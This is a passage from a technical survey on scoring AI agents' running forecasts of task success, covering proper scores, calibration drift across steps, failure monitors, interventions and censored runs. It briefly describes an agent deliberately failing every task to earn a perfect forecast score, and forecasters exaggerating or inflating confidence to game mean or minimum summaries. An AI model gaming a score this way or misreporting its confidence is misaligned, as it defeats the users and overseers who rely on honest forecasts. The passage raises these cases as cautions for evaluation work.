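Third, the forecaster cannot affect the first sum. The second sum is never negative, and because every weight is positive, it is zero only if cₜ = pₜ at every step. Other strictly proper scores replace the squared distance with a different quantity that is also zero only if cₜ = pₜ.

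The proof holds even when the forecasts in a run depend heavily on one another and share a single outcome, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values whether or not its terms are independent. Dependence makes the measured score less precise but does not change which forecast is best. The proof does require each forecast to use only the history available at its step, so an evaluator must not let a program revise its early forecasts after seeing later steps.

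The proof also assumes that the forecasts do not affect the agent. Raghu and colleagues warn against using the score alone as a reward for training the agent. An agent that deliberately failed every task and always forecast 0 would get a perfect score.

### Choosing the weights

Equal weights treat all steps alike. The default in the paper is a schedule that declines in a straight line,

wₜ = 2(T − t + 1) / (T(T + 1))

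where T is the number of steps. Raghu and colleagues recommend it when the forecast is meant to give early warning, and suggest weights that rise towards the end when late confidence matters most. For four steps, the declining weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

Suppose two forecasters watch the same four-step run, which fails because the agent makes an unnecessary database write at step 3. Forecaster A starts out optimistic but notices the mistake, while Forecaster B starts out cautious and misses it.

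| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Brier TPS, equal weights | Brier TPS, declining weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's forecast | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | | |
| A's penalty | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.263 | 0.327 |
| B's forecast | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | | |
| B's penalty | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.283 | 0.247 |

A scores better than B with equal weights but worse with declining weights. A forecaster who always stated pₜ would have the best expected score under both schedules, but the ranking of two imperfect forecasters can depend on the schedule. The evaluator should therefore choose the schedule before seeing any scores.

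Runs of different lengths cause a subtler problem. Raghu and colleagues make the weights add up to 1 within each run, using the number of steps the run actually took. Suppose that after its first step a run is equally likely to succeed at step 2 or to fail at step 10. With equal weights, the first forecast counts for 1/2 if the run succeeds and 1/10 if it fails. The forecast with the lowest expected Brier penalty is then

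(0.5 × 1/2) / (0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 1/10) ≈ 0.83

although the true probability is 0.5. With the declining schedule it is 0.79. Raghu and colleagues note that their theorem requires weights fixed in advance, and that schedules based on length apply it separately to runs of each length. But a forecaster in the middle of a run doesn't know how long the run will be.

One remedy is to make the weight depend only on the step number and never rescale it. Whether a run has reached step 10 is known at step 10, so the proof holds. The drawback is that long runs count for more.

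### Why the last, mean and lowest forecasts mislead

A common alternative is to score only the last, mean or lowest value in the trace, as *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* does with ECE and the Brier score. The choice of summary affects which method looks best. On ALFWorld, a method that makes the agent reconsider its low-confidence steps had a better Brier score than a more elaborate version when the last confidence was scored (0.202 against 0.218). When the same runs were scored by their mean confidence, the elaborate version did better (0.198 against 0.205), and its lead was larger with the minimum (0.176 against 0.191).

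The bigger problem is that two of these summaries can reward a false forecast. In the flight example, the first forecast is 0.5 and an honest second forecast is either 0.8 or 0.2. If it is 0.8, an honest forecaster's mean forecast is 0.65, with an expected Brier loss of 0.8 × 0.2 + (0.65 − 0.8)² = 0.1825. A forecaster who exaggerates the second forecast to 1 has a mean of 0.75 and an expected loss of 0.8 × 0.2 + (0.75 − 0.8)² = 0.1625. The exaggeration lowers the expected loss because it offsets the first forecast, which was correct when made but is now out of date.

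A forecaster can game the minimum in a different way, by opening with 1 instead of 0.5. The second number is then always the lower one, so the summary equals the updated probability. The table gives the expected Brier loss over both branches of the example.

| Forecasts | Last | Mean | Minimum | TPS, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: 0.5, then 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.160 | 0.1825 | 0.205 | 0.205 |
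| Exaggerated: 0.5, then 1 or 0 | 0.200 | 0.1625 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| Inflated start: 1, then 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.160 | 0.245 | 0.160 | 0.330 |

Scoring only the last forecast never penalises honesty, but it ignores all the earlier forecasts. The forecaster whose first forecast was 1 gets the same score as the honest one, even though that first forecast would have badly misled anyone deciding after the first step whether to let the agent continue.

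ECE makes the problem worse because it cannot detect lost discrimination. Raghu and colleagues point out that replacing every forecast with the average of its bin leaves ECE unchanged. When ECE is computed on the mean forecast, it can even rank an uninformative forecaster first. In the flight example, the honest forecaster's means are 0.65 and 0.35 and the success rates are 80% and 20%, so its ECE is 0.15. A forecaster that says 0.5 at both steps has an ECE of 0.

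Real forecasts show a similar conflict. Raghu and colleagues tested the last stated confidence and the mean confidence on τ²-bench. After recalibration, the last confidence had a much lower ECE (0.001 against 0.079), but the mean separated successes from failures better (AUROC of 0.604 against 0.534). An evaluator who looked only at ECE would have seen a large difference in quality, even though the two Brier scores were nearly identical (0.240 and 0.239).

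### Recalibrating forecasts on τ²-bench

The same experiments show how far a ranking measure and a proper score can diverge. Raghu and colleagues ran Gemma 4 31B on 90 airline, retail and telecom tasks, some of them several times. At every step, the agent stated the probability that it would eventually solve the task. Of the 278 runs, 201 ended with a clear outcome, and 44.3% of those succeeded. The stated probabilities clustered around 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00.

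The researchers then recalibrated the forecasts with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from stated probabilities to outcomes. They fitted one curve on each half of the runs and applied it to the other half, so no run influenced its own correction. The curves lowered forecasts of 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00 to roughly 0.33, 0.34 and 0.47.

AUROC changed by only 0.010, about 0.3 of its standard error. It changed only because pooling two halves with slightly different curves can reorder a few runs. The log version of the TPS improved by 5.67 nats (natural-log units), about 43 standard errors.

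Most of that improvement only brought the forecasts level with a constant forecast of the base rate, which had a log penalty of 0.687 on these runs. The recalibrated forecasts had a penalty of 0.679. The comparison slightly favors the constant, because the base rate came from the same runs on which it was scored, but the gain is still tiny. The agent's numbers contained a little information about which runs would succeed, and nearly all of the error came from their scale.

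Two sets of questions that the agent answered by searching Wikipedia gave similar results. All penalties in the table use the declining weights.

| Task set | Runs | AUROC, raw | Log penalty, raw | Log penalty, recalibrated | Log penalty, constant | Brier penalty, raw | Brier penalty, recalibrated | Brier penalty, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 201 | 0.623 | 6.351 | 0.679 | 0.687 | 0.543 | 0.243 | 0.247 |
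| HotpotQA | 1,529 | 0.556 | 2.642 | 0.677 | 0.679 | 0.356 | 0.242 | 0.243 |
| StrategyQA | 2,229 | 0.701 | 0.569 | 0.425 | 0.436 | 0.178 | 0.128 | 0.133 |

On all three task sets, the raw forecasts did worse than a constant forecast, and the recalibrated ones did slightly better. Four other signals, based on token probabilities, were not much of an improvement. On τ²-bench, they scored within 0.002 nats of the constant forecast after recalibration. On HotpotQA, the best of them scored 0.671, slightly better than stated confidence. These results come from one model in one agent setup, so they show that the measures can disagree this much, not that they usually do.

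### How much should a wrong forecast of 1 cost?

The figure of 5.67 nats depends heavily on the cap that the log score requires on forecasts. Raghu and colleagues set it at 0.999999, so a wrong forecast of 1 receives a penalty of 13.8 nats, compared with 3.0 for a wrong forecast of 0.95.

The published scores imply that roughly three quarters of the weighted forecasts in failed runs were 1.00, if the rest were between 0.90 and 0.95. A cap of 0.99 would have reduced the raw penalty from 6.35 to about 2.3 and the improvement from 5.67 to about 1.7. That cap is at least as easy to defend, because a model that writes probabilities to two decimal places has to round 0.997 to 1.00, and treating that answer as odds of a million to one assumes more precision than the format allows.

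Another test in the paper also suggests that moving forecasts away from 0 and 1 matters more than learning from outcomes. Raghu and colleagues applied several fixed transformations that changed the raw forecasts but preserved the ranking of the runs. One replaced every forecast x with 0.4 + 0.2x, which uses no outcomes. It turns forecasts between 0.90 and 1 into forecasts between 0.58 and 0.60, which have an average log loss of about 0.73 nats on runs with a 44% success rate. Avoiding extreme forecasts would therefore capture nearly all of the 5.67 nats.

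The Brier score does not have this problem, because it cannot exceed 1 for any forecast. It fell from 0.543 to 0.243 on τ²-bench, just below the constant forecast's 0.247, so the conclusion does not depend on the cap. An evaluator who reports the log score should state the cap and also report the Brier score. The log score's heavy penalty for forecasts that are certain and wrong can still be useful when such an error would be disastrous, for example if a forecast of 1 lets an agent transfer money without review.

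Raghu and colleagues also use a family of proper scores that lets the evaluator choose which mistakes matter. Imagine many users, each of whom lets the agent continue only if the forecast is above some threshold k. A user loses k when a run that continues ends in failure, and 1 − k when they stop a run that would have succeeded. Averaging these losses over all thresholds, with weight

k^(α−1) (1 − k)^(β−1)

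gives a strictly proper score for any positive α and β. With α = β = 1, all thresholds count equally and the result is half the Brier score. With α = 2 and β = 4, the weight peaks at k = 0.25, which suits users who intervene only when success looks unlikely.

### Does the forecast move by the right amount?

A proper score needs outcomes. The martingale property also allows a check on the sequence of forecasts itself, which the economists Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, developed for human beliefs. They define the *movement* of a forecast as the sum of its squared changes, and its *uncertainty* as c(1 − c), which is highest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1. For a rational forecaster, the expected movement over any stretch equals the expected fall in uncertainty:

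E[Σₜ (cₜ₊₁ − cₜ)²] = E[c_start(1 − c_start) − c_end(1 − c_end)]

The proof needs one line of algebra. For a single step, movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals

(2cₜ − 1)(cₜ − cₜ₊₁)

The first factor is already fixed when the forecaster states cₜ, and the second averages to zero because a rational forecast has no expected change. Summing over the steps gives the result.

In the flight example, the forecast moves from 0.5 to 0.8 or 0.2, a squared change of 0.09, and uncertainty falls from 0.25 to 0.16. The outcome then adds an average squared change of 0.16 and removes the remaining uncertainty. The total movement is 0.25, equal to the initial uncertainty. The forecaster who exaggerated to 1 or 0 moves by 0.25 at first and then moves to the opposite extreme in a fifth of the runs, for an average total of 0.45, which is 80% more than the initial uncertainty.

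Within a run, the check needs no labels, so an evaluator can apply it to ungraded trajectories. It becomes far more useful when the outcome is added as a final forecast of 0 or 1. Without the outcome, an agent that says 0.95 at every step passes because its forecast and uncertainty never change. With the outcome, the same agent has a starting uncertainty of 0.0475 and fails badly if it succeeds half the time. A constant forecast of the base rate passes with or without the outcome, so the check detects irrational updating but not a lack of information.

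The check also cannot detect a forecaster who always moves from 0.5 to 0.75, because the factor 2cₜ − 1 is zero when the forecast is 0.5. It can miss opposite errors too, because they cancel. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people and markets tend to overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. An agent with the same tendency might overreact to routine tool results, underreact to a clear error message, and still have about the right total movement.

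Random variation in the stated numbers biases the result towards too much movement, because it adds twice the variance of the noise at each step. If an agent's answers vary with a standard deviation of 0.05, thirty steps add about 0.15, more than half of the 0.25 total movement expected of a rational forecast that starts at 0.5. Augenblick and Rabin argue in the 2019 version of their paper that large random swings may be better seen as a fault in the forecaster than as measurement error. That is surely right for a supervisor who acts on each number as it arrives.

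The check also needs enough movement. The 2019 version's rule of thumb is to use the usual normal approximation only when the total movement across all sequences is at least 3. For complete runs, the starting uncertainties should therefore add up to at least 3, which takes 12 runs if the forecasts start at 0.5 but about 300 if they start at 0.99.

By this check, the forecasts of more than three thousand people predicting geopolitical events moved about 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. A program's estimates of each team's chance of winning during baseball games, which are similar to a running forecast for an agent, moved slightly too little.

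### Tests of belief movement in language models

Nobody appears to have published this check on an agent's running forecast of its own success. The nearest application is in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Five language models chose experiments over ten rounds, for example to find the best conditions for a chemical reaction, and received the results after each round. Another model read their reasoning and estimated how likely they thought each option was to be part of the best combination. The estimated beliefs of all five models moved too much, most of all after the first results.

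Akke and colleagues corrected for the spurious movement caused by noise in the estimates. When noise raises one estimate, the next change is more likely to be downward, so the amount of noise can be estimated from how strongly consecutive changes tend to reverse. They tested the correction on a simulated rational agent with noise added to its beliefs. The uncorrected check wrongly showed excess movement of 0.024 per step, and the corrected one showed none. If a model regularly overshot and then reversed itself, the correction would also remove some of that real overreaction, so the corrected result may understate excess movement.

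*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested the martingale property more directly, by checking whether a model's initial belief predicts how that belief will change. The study compared models' beliefs before and after reasoning about future events, contested opinions and the acceptance of academic papers. Beliefs tended to move further in the direction they already leaned, and where the true answers were available, a stronger tendency was associated with worse Brier scores. Akke and colleagues found the opposite. Noise cannot explain the entrenchment, since it biases this test towards overreaction. The difference in tasks is a more likely explanation for the conflicting results, because the models in the biochemical study received new experimental results in every round, while those in *Martingale Score* often had only their own reasoning to go on.

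Neither study measured a forecast of task success. An agent in the middle of a run combines both situations, because it receives new evidence from its tools and rereads its own earlier reasoning, so the direction of the error is hard to predict. Barkan and colleagues collected forecasts after every tool call, and these are already in the form needed for the check.

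## How forecast quality changes from the start to the end of a run

A score that sums penalties over a whole run does not show when the forecasts were wrong, and errors in opposite directions can cancel out when forecasts from different steps are pooled to check calibration. Suppose 100 runs reach step 2 and 60 of them eventually succeed. Fifty are still running at step 8, and 15 of those succeed. An agent that states a 0.5 chance of success at both steps is too pessimistic by 0.10 at step 2 and too optimistic by 0.20 at step 8. Yet it looks perfectly calibrated when the steps are pooled, because 75 of its 150 forecasts belong to successful runs. Someone deciding whether to stop a run at step 8 needs to know the error at that step.

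### The pooled error and the signed gap

Lin and colleagues define a pooled calibration error, which applies the ECE formula to all scoring points together, so each bin holds similar forecasts regardless of step. To see how the error varies by position, one computes it separately for each step and reports the average and the largest value. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) defines a similar pair of measures for conversations, one over all turns and one for each turn.

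The signed gap at step t is simpler:

g(t) = mean forecast at step t − success rate of the runs that reached step t

It shows the direction of the error, and because it needs no bins, it can be estimated from fewer runs.

Lin and colleagues tried these measures on 300 HotpotQA questions. The agent, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, could search for articles or give an answer, and had at most six steps. At each step it stated the probability that its final answer would be correct, which produced 954 forecasts to score. The pooled error was 0.125, with a 95% interval of 0.102 to 0.165.

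| Step | Signed gap | Signed gap after recalibration | Mean forecast | Success rate | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.166 | −0.072 | 0.490 | 0.657 | 300 |
| 2 | −0.025 | −0.027 | 0.634 | 0.659 | 299 |
| 3 | +0.163 | +0.014 | 0.842 | 0.680 | 256 |
| 4 | +0.278 | +0.263 | 0.624 | 0.345 | 55 |
| 5 | +0.283 | +0.316 | 0.559 | 0.276 | 29 |
| 6 | +0.320 | +0.414 | 0.453 | 0.133 | 15 |

Averaged over all 954 points, the forecasts were only about 0.01 too high, but they were too low at step 1 and much too high at step 6. The mean forecast fell only from 0.49 to 0.45 between those steps, while the share of runs that went on to succeed fell from 66% to 13%. About nine in ten successful runs had finished by step 3, so a run still going at step 6 was unlikely to succeed, and the agent did not lower its forecast nearly enough to reflect this.

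This also explains why recalibration failed at the late steps. Lin and colleagues fitted one increasing curve to all the forecasts, which cut the pooled error to 0.028. A single curve maps a forecast of 0.5 to the same number at step 1 and step 6. Since 855 of the 954 points came from the first three steps, the curve mostly corrected those, and the gaps at steps 5 and 6 grew slightly. A correction that also used the step number could in principle fix both the early and late steps, but 15 runs are too few to fit one reliably at step 6.

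The split version of ECE did not reveal the drift. Its largest value was 2.3 times the pooled error, close to the typical ratio of 2.2 that Lin and colleagues found when they simulated a forecaster that was calibrated at every step. The simulated ratio was this high because small groups inflate ECE by chance. They had also excluded steps with fewer than 30 forecasts from this measure, which removed the two steps with the largest gaps. The signed gap showed the drift much more clearly, and was 0.38 higher over steps 4 to 6 than over steps 1 and 2, with an interval of 0.25 to 0.51.

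### Why the fraction of the run is the wrong scale

Many studies plot forecast quality against t/T, the fraction of the run completed. A supervisor watching a live run knows the current step t but not the final length T, so they cannot use such a plot to look up the error for the current forecast. They can if quality is plotted against the step number or the share of the step limit used so far.

The choice can even reverse the result. In the HotpotQA data, the agent was underconfident at step 1 but overconfident in the first quarter of the run. A three-step run has no forecast in its first quarter, because its first step ends a third of the way through. The first quarter therefore contains only the opening forecasts of the 55 runs that lasted at least four steps, and only 35% of those runs succeeded.

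### The same drift in other agents

Lin and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA test with Gemini 3.1 Pro and measured the same gaps in the ALFWorld episodes described earlier. In the table, "early" means steps 1 and 2 on HotpotQA, and "late" means step 4 onwards. On ALFWorld, "early" means steps 1 to 10, and "late" means steps 41 to 50.

| Agent and task | Early signed gap | Late signed gap |
|---|---|---|
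| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | −0.096 | +0.286 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | +0.245 | +0.608 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | −0.117 | +0.420 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | +0.301 | +0.832 |

Gemini answered more questions correctly than Qwen (71.7%), but its pooled error of 0.248 was twice as large, and it was overconfident at every step. Its late gap between confidence and accuracy was estimated from only 13 forecasts, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.84. The models differed in whether they were underconfident or overconfident early on, but all four agents became more overconfident as their runs went on.

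Part of this drift arises because successful runs tend to finish early, leaving a larger share of failing runs at later steps. Even an agent that never changed its forecast would therefore drift towards overconfidence. Agents can see how many steps they have taken, though, so they could adjust their forecasts to account for this.

The Llama episodes show that forecasts can have a low pooled error and still be far off at a particular step. Recalibration reduced the pooled error to below 0.001, but only by changing nearly every forecast to 0.11, the share of all scoring points that belonged to successful runs. At step 1, 31.7% of the runs would eventually succeed, so the recalibrated forecast was about 0.21 too low.

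### Research agents and the last step

Calibration can worsen while the ranking of runs improves. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well an agent's confidence separated successes from failures as the run progressed. The study tested five open models on 200 BrowseComp questions, which require persistent web searching, 289 questions from BrowseComp's Chinese counterpart, and 157 expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Each model attempted every question eight times, with up to 80 tool calls per attempt. Using only runs of at least 11 steps, the researchers compared the model's stated confidence with four signals based on token probabilities.

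At the end of a run, stated confidence had a mean AUROC of 0.85 over the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Halfway through, none of the five signals exceeded 0.60, and at 90% of the run all were still below 0.70. A classifier trained on all five did not beat stated confidence at any point.

Li and colleagues attribute this to the way agents search. An agent often abandons one line of enquiry for another, and its confidence in the abandoned line has little bearing on the final answer. They detected these switches by searching for phrases like "let me try a different approach". Manual checks showed the detector missed about a quarter of the switches but almost never flagged one that hadn't happened. It found at least one switch in 87% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 per run.

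In the steps just before the last switch, the correlation between confidence and correctness was below 0.15 for every combination. Five steps after the switch, it had risen to between 0.3 and 0.5. Hard questions could cause both more switching and poor forecasts, so Li and colleagues also compared GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs within groups of similar difficulty. AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.74 on hard questions, from 0.54 to 0.82 on medium ones and from 0.57 to 0.77 on easy ones.

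This evidence fits the explanation, but confidence might have improved without any switch, because five steps after the last switch is also five steps closer to the answer. A better test would compare runs with and without a switch at the same distance from the end. The results on Humanity's Last Exam also give some reason for doubt, because confidence was weak halfway through those runs too, although only 37% of them contained a detected switch.

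The wording of the question also matters, and Li and colleagues did not ask for a running forecast in any of their three prompts. In the main experiment, they asked how likely the current step was to yield relevant information, which is a form of step confidence. There is no reason to expect a useful search to predict a correct answer forty steps later. They tried the other two prompts with one model and saw the same weak start and late rise, but in both they asked about success if the agent continued along its current path. An agent that expects to change course can honestly give a low answer to that question and still expect to succeed.

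The different question and scale may also explain why overconfidence fell during these runs but rose in the tests by Lin and colleagues. Halfway through, mean confidence was 77% and the success rate was 31%. By the end, mean confidence had fallen to 65%. Li and colleagues measured progress as a fraction of each run, so the same runs contributed at both points and successful runs did not drop out.

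### Restarting after the end or intervening midway

Li and colleagues also compared two ways of acting on confidence, with two models on all three benchmarks. One, from *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, made the agent stop and reconsider whenever its confidence fell below 0.8. The other waited for the final answer and, if confidence was below 0.9, restarted the task and told the agent its previous answer was probably wrong. It allowed up to ten attempts. With a similar number of steps, restarting gave higher accuracy in every case.

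This is a good reason to prefer that restart policy on research tasks, but it does not show that information from midway through a run is useless. The two policies differ in both what the agent does and when, and Li and colleagues did not test a restart halfway through. A fresh attempt can help even if the confidence signal is poor, because a second try sometimes succeeds by chance. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) recommends judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure, and comparing actions at equal numbers of attempts.

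### Can early signals predict failure?

In *Last Step Matters*, Li and colleagues also tested three of the models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and found that stated confidence was considerably more informative halfway through. The claim in the paper's subtitle that early uncertainty cannot predict failure in long-horizon agents is therefore too strong.

| Model | Research tasks, halfway | Research tasks, end | Terminal-Bench, halfway | Terminal-Bench, end |
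|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.583 | 0.855 | 0.655 | 0.851 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0.585 | 0.851 | 0.781 | 0.866 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.594 | 0.852 | 0.717 | 0.789 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.561 | 0.876 | not tested | not tested |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.671 | 0.820 | not tested | not tested |

They suggest the difference depends on whether actions leave lasting changes. A search that leads nowhere only wastes time, while a bad edit to a file stays there until the agent repairs it, so an early problem is more likely to affect the result in coding tasks. Agents also switched approach less often on Terminal-Bench, in 50% of runs and about twice per run. But the two kinds of task differ in many other ways, and three models on one coding benchmark are too few to establish the cause.

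Forecast quality also depends on where the forecast comes from. Li and colleagues had another model, GLM-5.1, read unfinished BrowseComp runs by GLM-4.7 and look for signs such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through a run, this monitor's assessment had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's own confidence. By the end, the agent's confidence was the better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.93 compared with 0.81 for the monitor. The first half of the trajectory therefore contained information that the agent's stated confidence did not yet reflect.

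Training on outcomes can help a model predict failure early in a run. *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned small language models to predict failure in coding runs from the three most recent steps. At step 5, their AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.65 across two benchmarks and two agents. Without this training, the same models scored 0.45 and 0.49 on one agent's runs, which is no better than guessing.

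The strongest early results come from classifiers trained on agents' internal activations. In *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026), such classifiers reached AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.81 for two small models after one round of TextCraft, a crafting game. On WebShop, the AUROC for one model rose from 0.59 in round 1 to 0.90 in round 3, while for another it was close to chance for the first two rounds. Signals based only on the agents' behaviour became useful around rounds 3 and 4.

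However, "early" means different things in these studies. More than a third of Ruan and colleagues' episodes ended within two rounds, so round 1 was at least halfway through those episodes. Li and colleagues excluded runs shorter than 11 steps, which probably removed many easy questions that would have been simple to rank. A high early AUROC can also come from recognising hard tasks instead of bad runs, which is why *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) compares runs of the same task. *Divergent Paths* (2026) finds differences in actions and observations between successful and failed runs of the same task, so difficulty is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

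The results of Li and colleagues support the narrower claim that, on tasks that are mostly searching, an agent's confidence in its current step or path predicts the outcome poorly until the agent has settled on an answer.

### When a forecast is worth acting on

Even a perfectly accurate forecast only describes what will happen if the agent continues. Whether to intervene depends on what would happen otherwise. Lin and colleagues express this as the difference between two expected values, given the history:

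value of intervening = E[utility | intervene, hₜ] − E[utility | continue, hₜ]

The best action can differ between two runs that have the same correct forecast. Suppose a completed flight change is worth 1, a failed one is worth 0, and asking a human to take over subtracts 0.2. In both runs, the agent has a 0.3 chance of success if it continues. In the first, it has misread the policy but changed nothing, and a human would succeed 95% of the time, so asking for help is better than continuing by 0.95 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.45. In the second, it has already made a change that nobody can undo, and a human would also succeed only 30% of the time, so asking for help is worse than continuing by 0.2. A threshold on the forecast is enough to choose the best action only in simpler cases, such as when the alternative to continuing always has the same value.

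*Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) found many such cases in ALFWorld. The researchers returned agents to the same point in a run and tried each of three options from there, which were continuing, handing over to an expert, and quitting. Among points with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% and quitting in 48%. Recalibrating the agents' stated confidence cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but did not improve decisions based on it, because points that needed opposite actions still had similar scores.

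Training the same type of model on the same inputs to predict the value of handing over to an expert, instead of the risk of failure, reduced the average loss compared with the best available action from 0.513 to 0.094. The expert in this test was an oracle, which makes handing over unusually valuable. With GPT-5.4 as the expert on 300 new tasks, a controller trained on the results of intervening handed over less often than one triggered by failure risk (35% of runs against 48%) and succeeded more often (45% against 37%). The gains were small on two sets of reasoning questions.

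An intervention can also ruin a run that would have succeeded. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, write the change in the success rate as

change = f · r − (1 − f) · d

where f is the failure rate without intervention, r is the share of failing runs that the intervention rescues, and d is the share of successful runs that it spoils. Intervening helps only if f is greater than d / (r + d). They trained a model to predict failure and used it to trigger either a warning or a retry of the latest action. It had an AUROC of 0.94, although on steps from only 21 held-out tasks. On HotpotQA, the interventions reduced MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to at most 38.5%, while GLM-4.7 lost between 0 and 4 points.

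On ALFWorld, where Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time in a pilot, r was about 0.12 and d about 0.56, so the threshold was 82% and the formula predicted a small gain. In the full test, the best intervention raised the success rate by 2.8 points. Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the agent's reaction to being interrupted matters more than the predictor's accuracy. The two are partly linked, however, because a predictor that raised fewer false alarms would also spoil fewer successful runs.

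Monitoring has a price as well. If stopping early avoids a share g of the original running cost, monitoring adds a share m, and the monitor wrongly stops a share k of the successful runs, the cost per solved task changes by a factor of

(1 − g + m) / (1 − k)

Liang and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 to monitor Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs on SWE-bench Verified. This monitor had the highest AUROC in their study, 0.747, and avoided 16.0% of the running cost. But the monitoring cost 44.9% as much as the runs, and 4.3% of the successful runs were lost, so the cost per solved task rose by 35%. Their own small monitor had an AUROC of only 0.622 on GPT-5.6 Luna's runs, but it cut the cost per solved task by 4.5% because its checks cost almost nothing.

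Cost per solved task doesn't show how many runs a monitor stops that would have succeeded. With the same threshold on SWE-bench Pro, the small monitor stopped 27.8% of Luna's successful runs, yet the cost per solved task fell by 24%. That is a good trade if any solved task will do, but not if the user needs a particular bug fixed. Successful runs were longer on this benchmark, which may have contributed to the mistaken stops because each additional check is another chance to stop a good run.

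When to act depends on what the agent can still undo. In the ALFWorld episodes where the first error came early, only 3% of Qwen's runs and 6% of Llama's succeeded, so a warning is of little use once the agent has run out of steps. For the flight change, the warning has to come before the agent writes to the database. A research agent that only reads web pages can usually wait until its final answer and then try again, though this takes more computation.

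## Runs that stop before their outcome is known

Every score described so far needs an outcome for each run, but some runs end without one. The agent may reach a limit on steps or tokens, a tool may crash, or the agent may write an action that the software around it cannot read. A run is *censored* if it stopped before its outcome was determined.

How often this happens varies a lot between benchmarks. Raghu and colleagues recorded how each of their Gemma 4 31B runs ended.

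| Task set | Step limit | Runs | Outcome known | Reached step limit | Unreadable output | Tool or environment error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 16 | 2,290 | 2,229 | 59 | 2 | 0 |
| τ²-bench | 50 | 278 | 201 | 1 | 0 | 76 |
| HotpotQA | 7 | 2,000 | 1,529 | 458 | 13 | 0 |
| WebShop | 30 | 500 | 163 | 145 | 192 | 0 |

An evaluator who scored only the finished runs would keep 97% of the StrategyQA data but only 33% of the WebShop data.

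### Dropping censored runs or counting them as failures

Suppose 100 runs each receive a forecast of 0.6. Sixty finish, 45 of them successfully, and a step limit cuts off the other 40. Suppose also that 12 of those 40 (30%) would have succeeded with more steps.

| Treatment of the 40 runs | Success rate | Signed gap | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 75% | −0.15 | 0.210 |
| Count them as failures | 45% | +0.15 | 0.270 |
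| Let them finish | 57% | +0.03 | 0.246 |

The forecast is nearly right, but it looks underconfident if the evaluator drops the 40 unfinished runs, and overconfident by the same amount if the evaluator counts them as failures. With no information about those runs, an evaluator could conclude only that the success rate is between 45% and 85%. Collecting more runs under the same limit would not narrow that range.

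Raghu and colleagues measured how often cut-off HotpotQA runs succeed when allowed to continue. They took 100 runs that had reached the seven-step limit and let the agent continue each one up to ten times. In the 87 runs with at least five usable continuations, the average success rate was 24%, with a 95% interval of 15% to 33%. The success rate on HotpotQA is 58% among finished runs and 45% if the cut-off runs count as failures. If the 24% rate applied to all 458 cut-off runs, the overall success rate would be about 50%.

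Success rates varied widely around the average. In 68% of the 87 runs, no continuation succeeded, while in 23% more than half did. Some of these agents were stuck, and others needed only a little more time.

### Whether the stop depends on how the run was going

Raghu and colleagues extend their trajectory score to censored runs under two assumptions:

T* ⊥ C | X

Y ⊥ (C, Δ) | h_z

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". T* is the step at which the outcome would have been settled, C is the step at which an outside limit applies, and X is the task. Δ is 1 if the outcome was observed and 0 if not, and h_z is the history at step z, where the run ended. The first line means that, for a given task, the timing of the limit is unrelated to how long the agent would have needed. The second means that, once the history is known, the fact that the run stopped there gives no further information about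 the outcome.

A step limit fixed in advance satisfies both assumptions. The censored runs still differ from the finished ones, because a fixed limit always cuts off the longest runs and failing runs tend to be long. Dropping the censored runs can therefore bias the results even when both assumptions hold.

Unreadable output differs in that the agent's own behaviour ends the run. Raghu and colleagues allowed two repair attempts at each step before giving up, and they excluded these runs because malformed output is probably associated with a lower chance of success. Excluding them also affects the results. To a customer, an agent that stops halfway because its reply can't be parsed has failed, so a test of the whole deployed system should count such runs as failures.

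Some crashes are unrelated to the run, such as those caused by an outage at the model provider, but others are caused by the agent, such as when it fills the disk with its own files. Stops due to a time limit can also be ambiguous, because clock time includes waiting for a busy server. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) maintains an evaluation framework that can limit working time instead, which excludes such waits. AISI's *Setting Limits* advises setting a clock limit as well, because working time can be undercounted.

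It helps if evaluators publish why each run stopped. In *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026), a test of tool-using agents under fixed budgets, most failed runs ended because they hit a limit in the surrounding software. The paper recommends reporting which limit ended each failed run and how often each agent was cut off.

### The exact score and the pessimistic one

Let p_z be the probability that a censored run would have succeeded, given its history at the cut-off. Raghu and colleagues score the forecasts up to that step as

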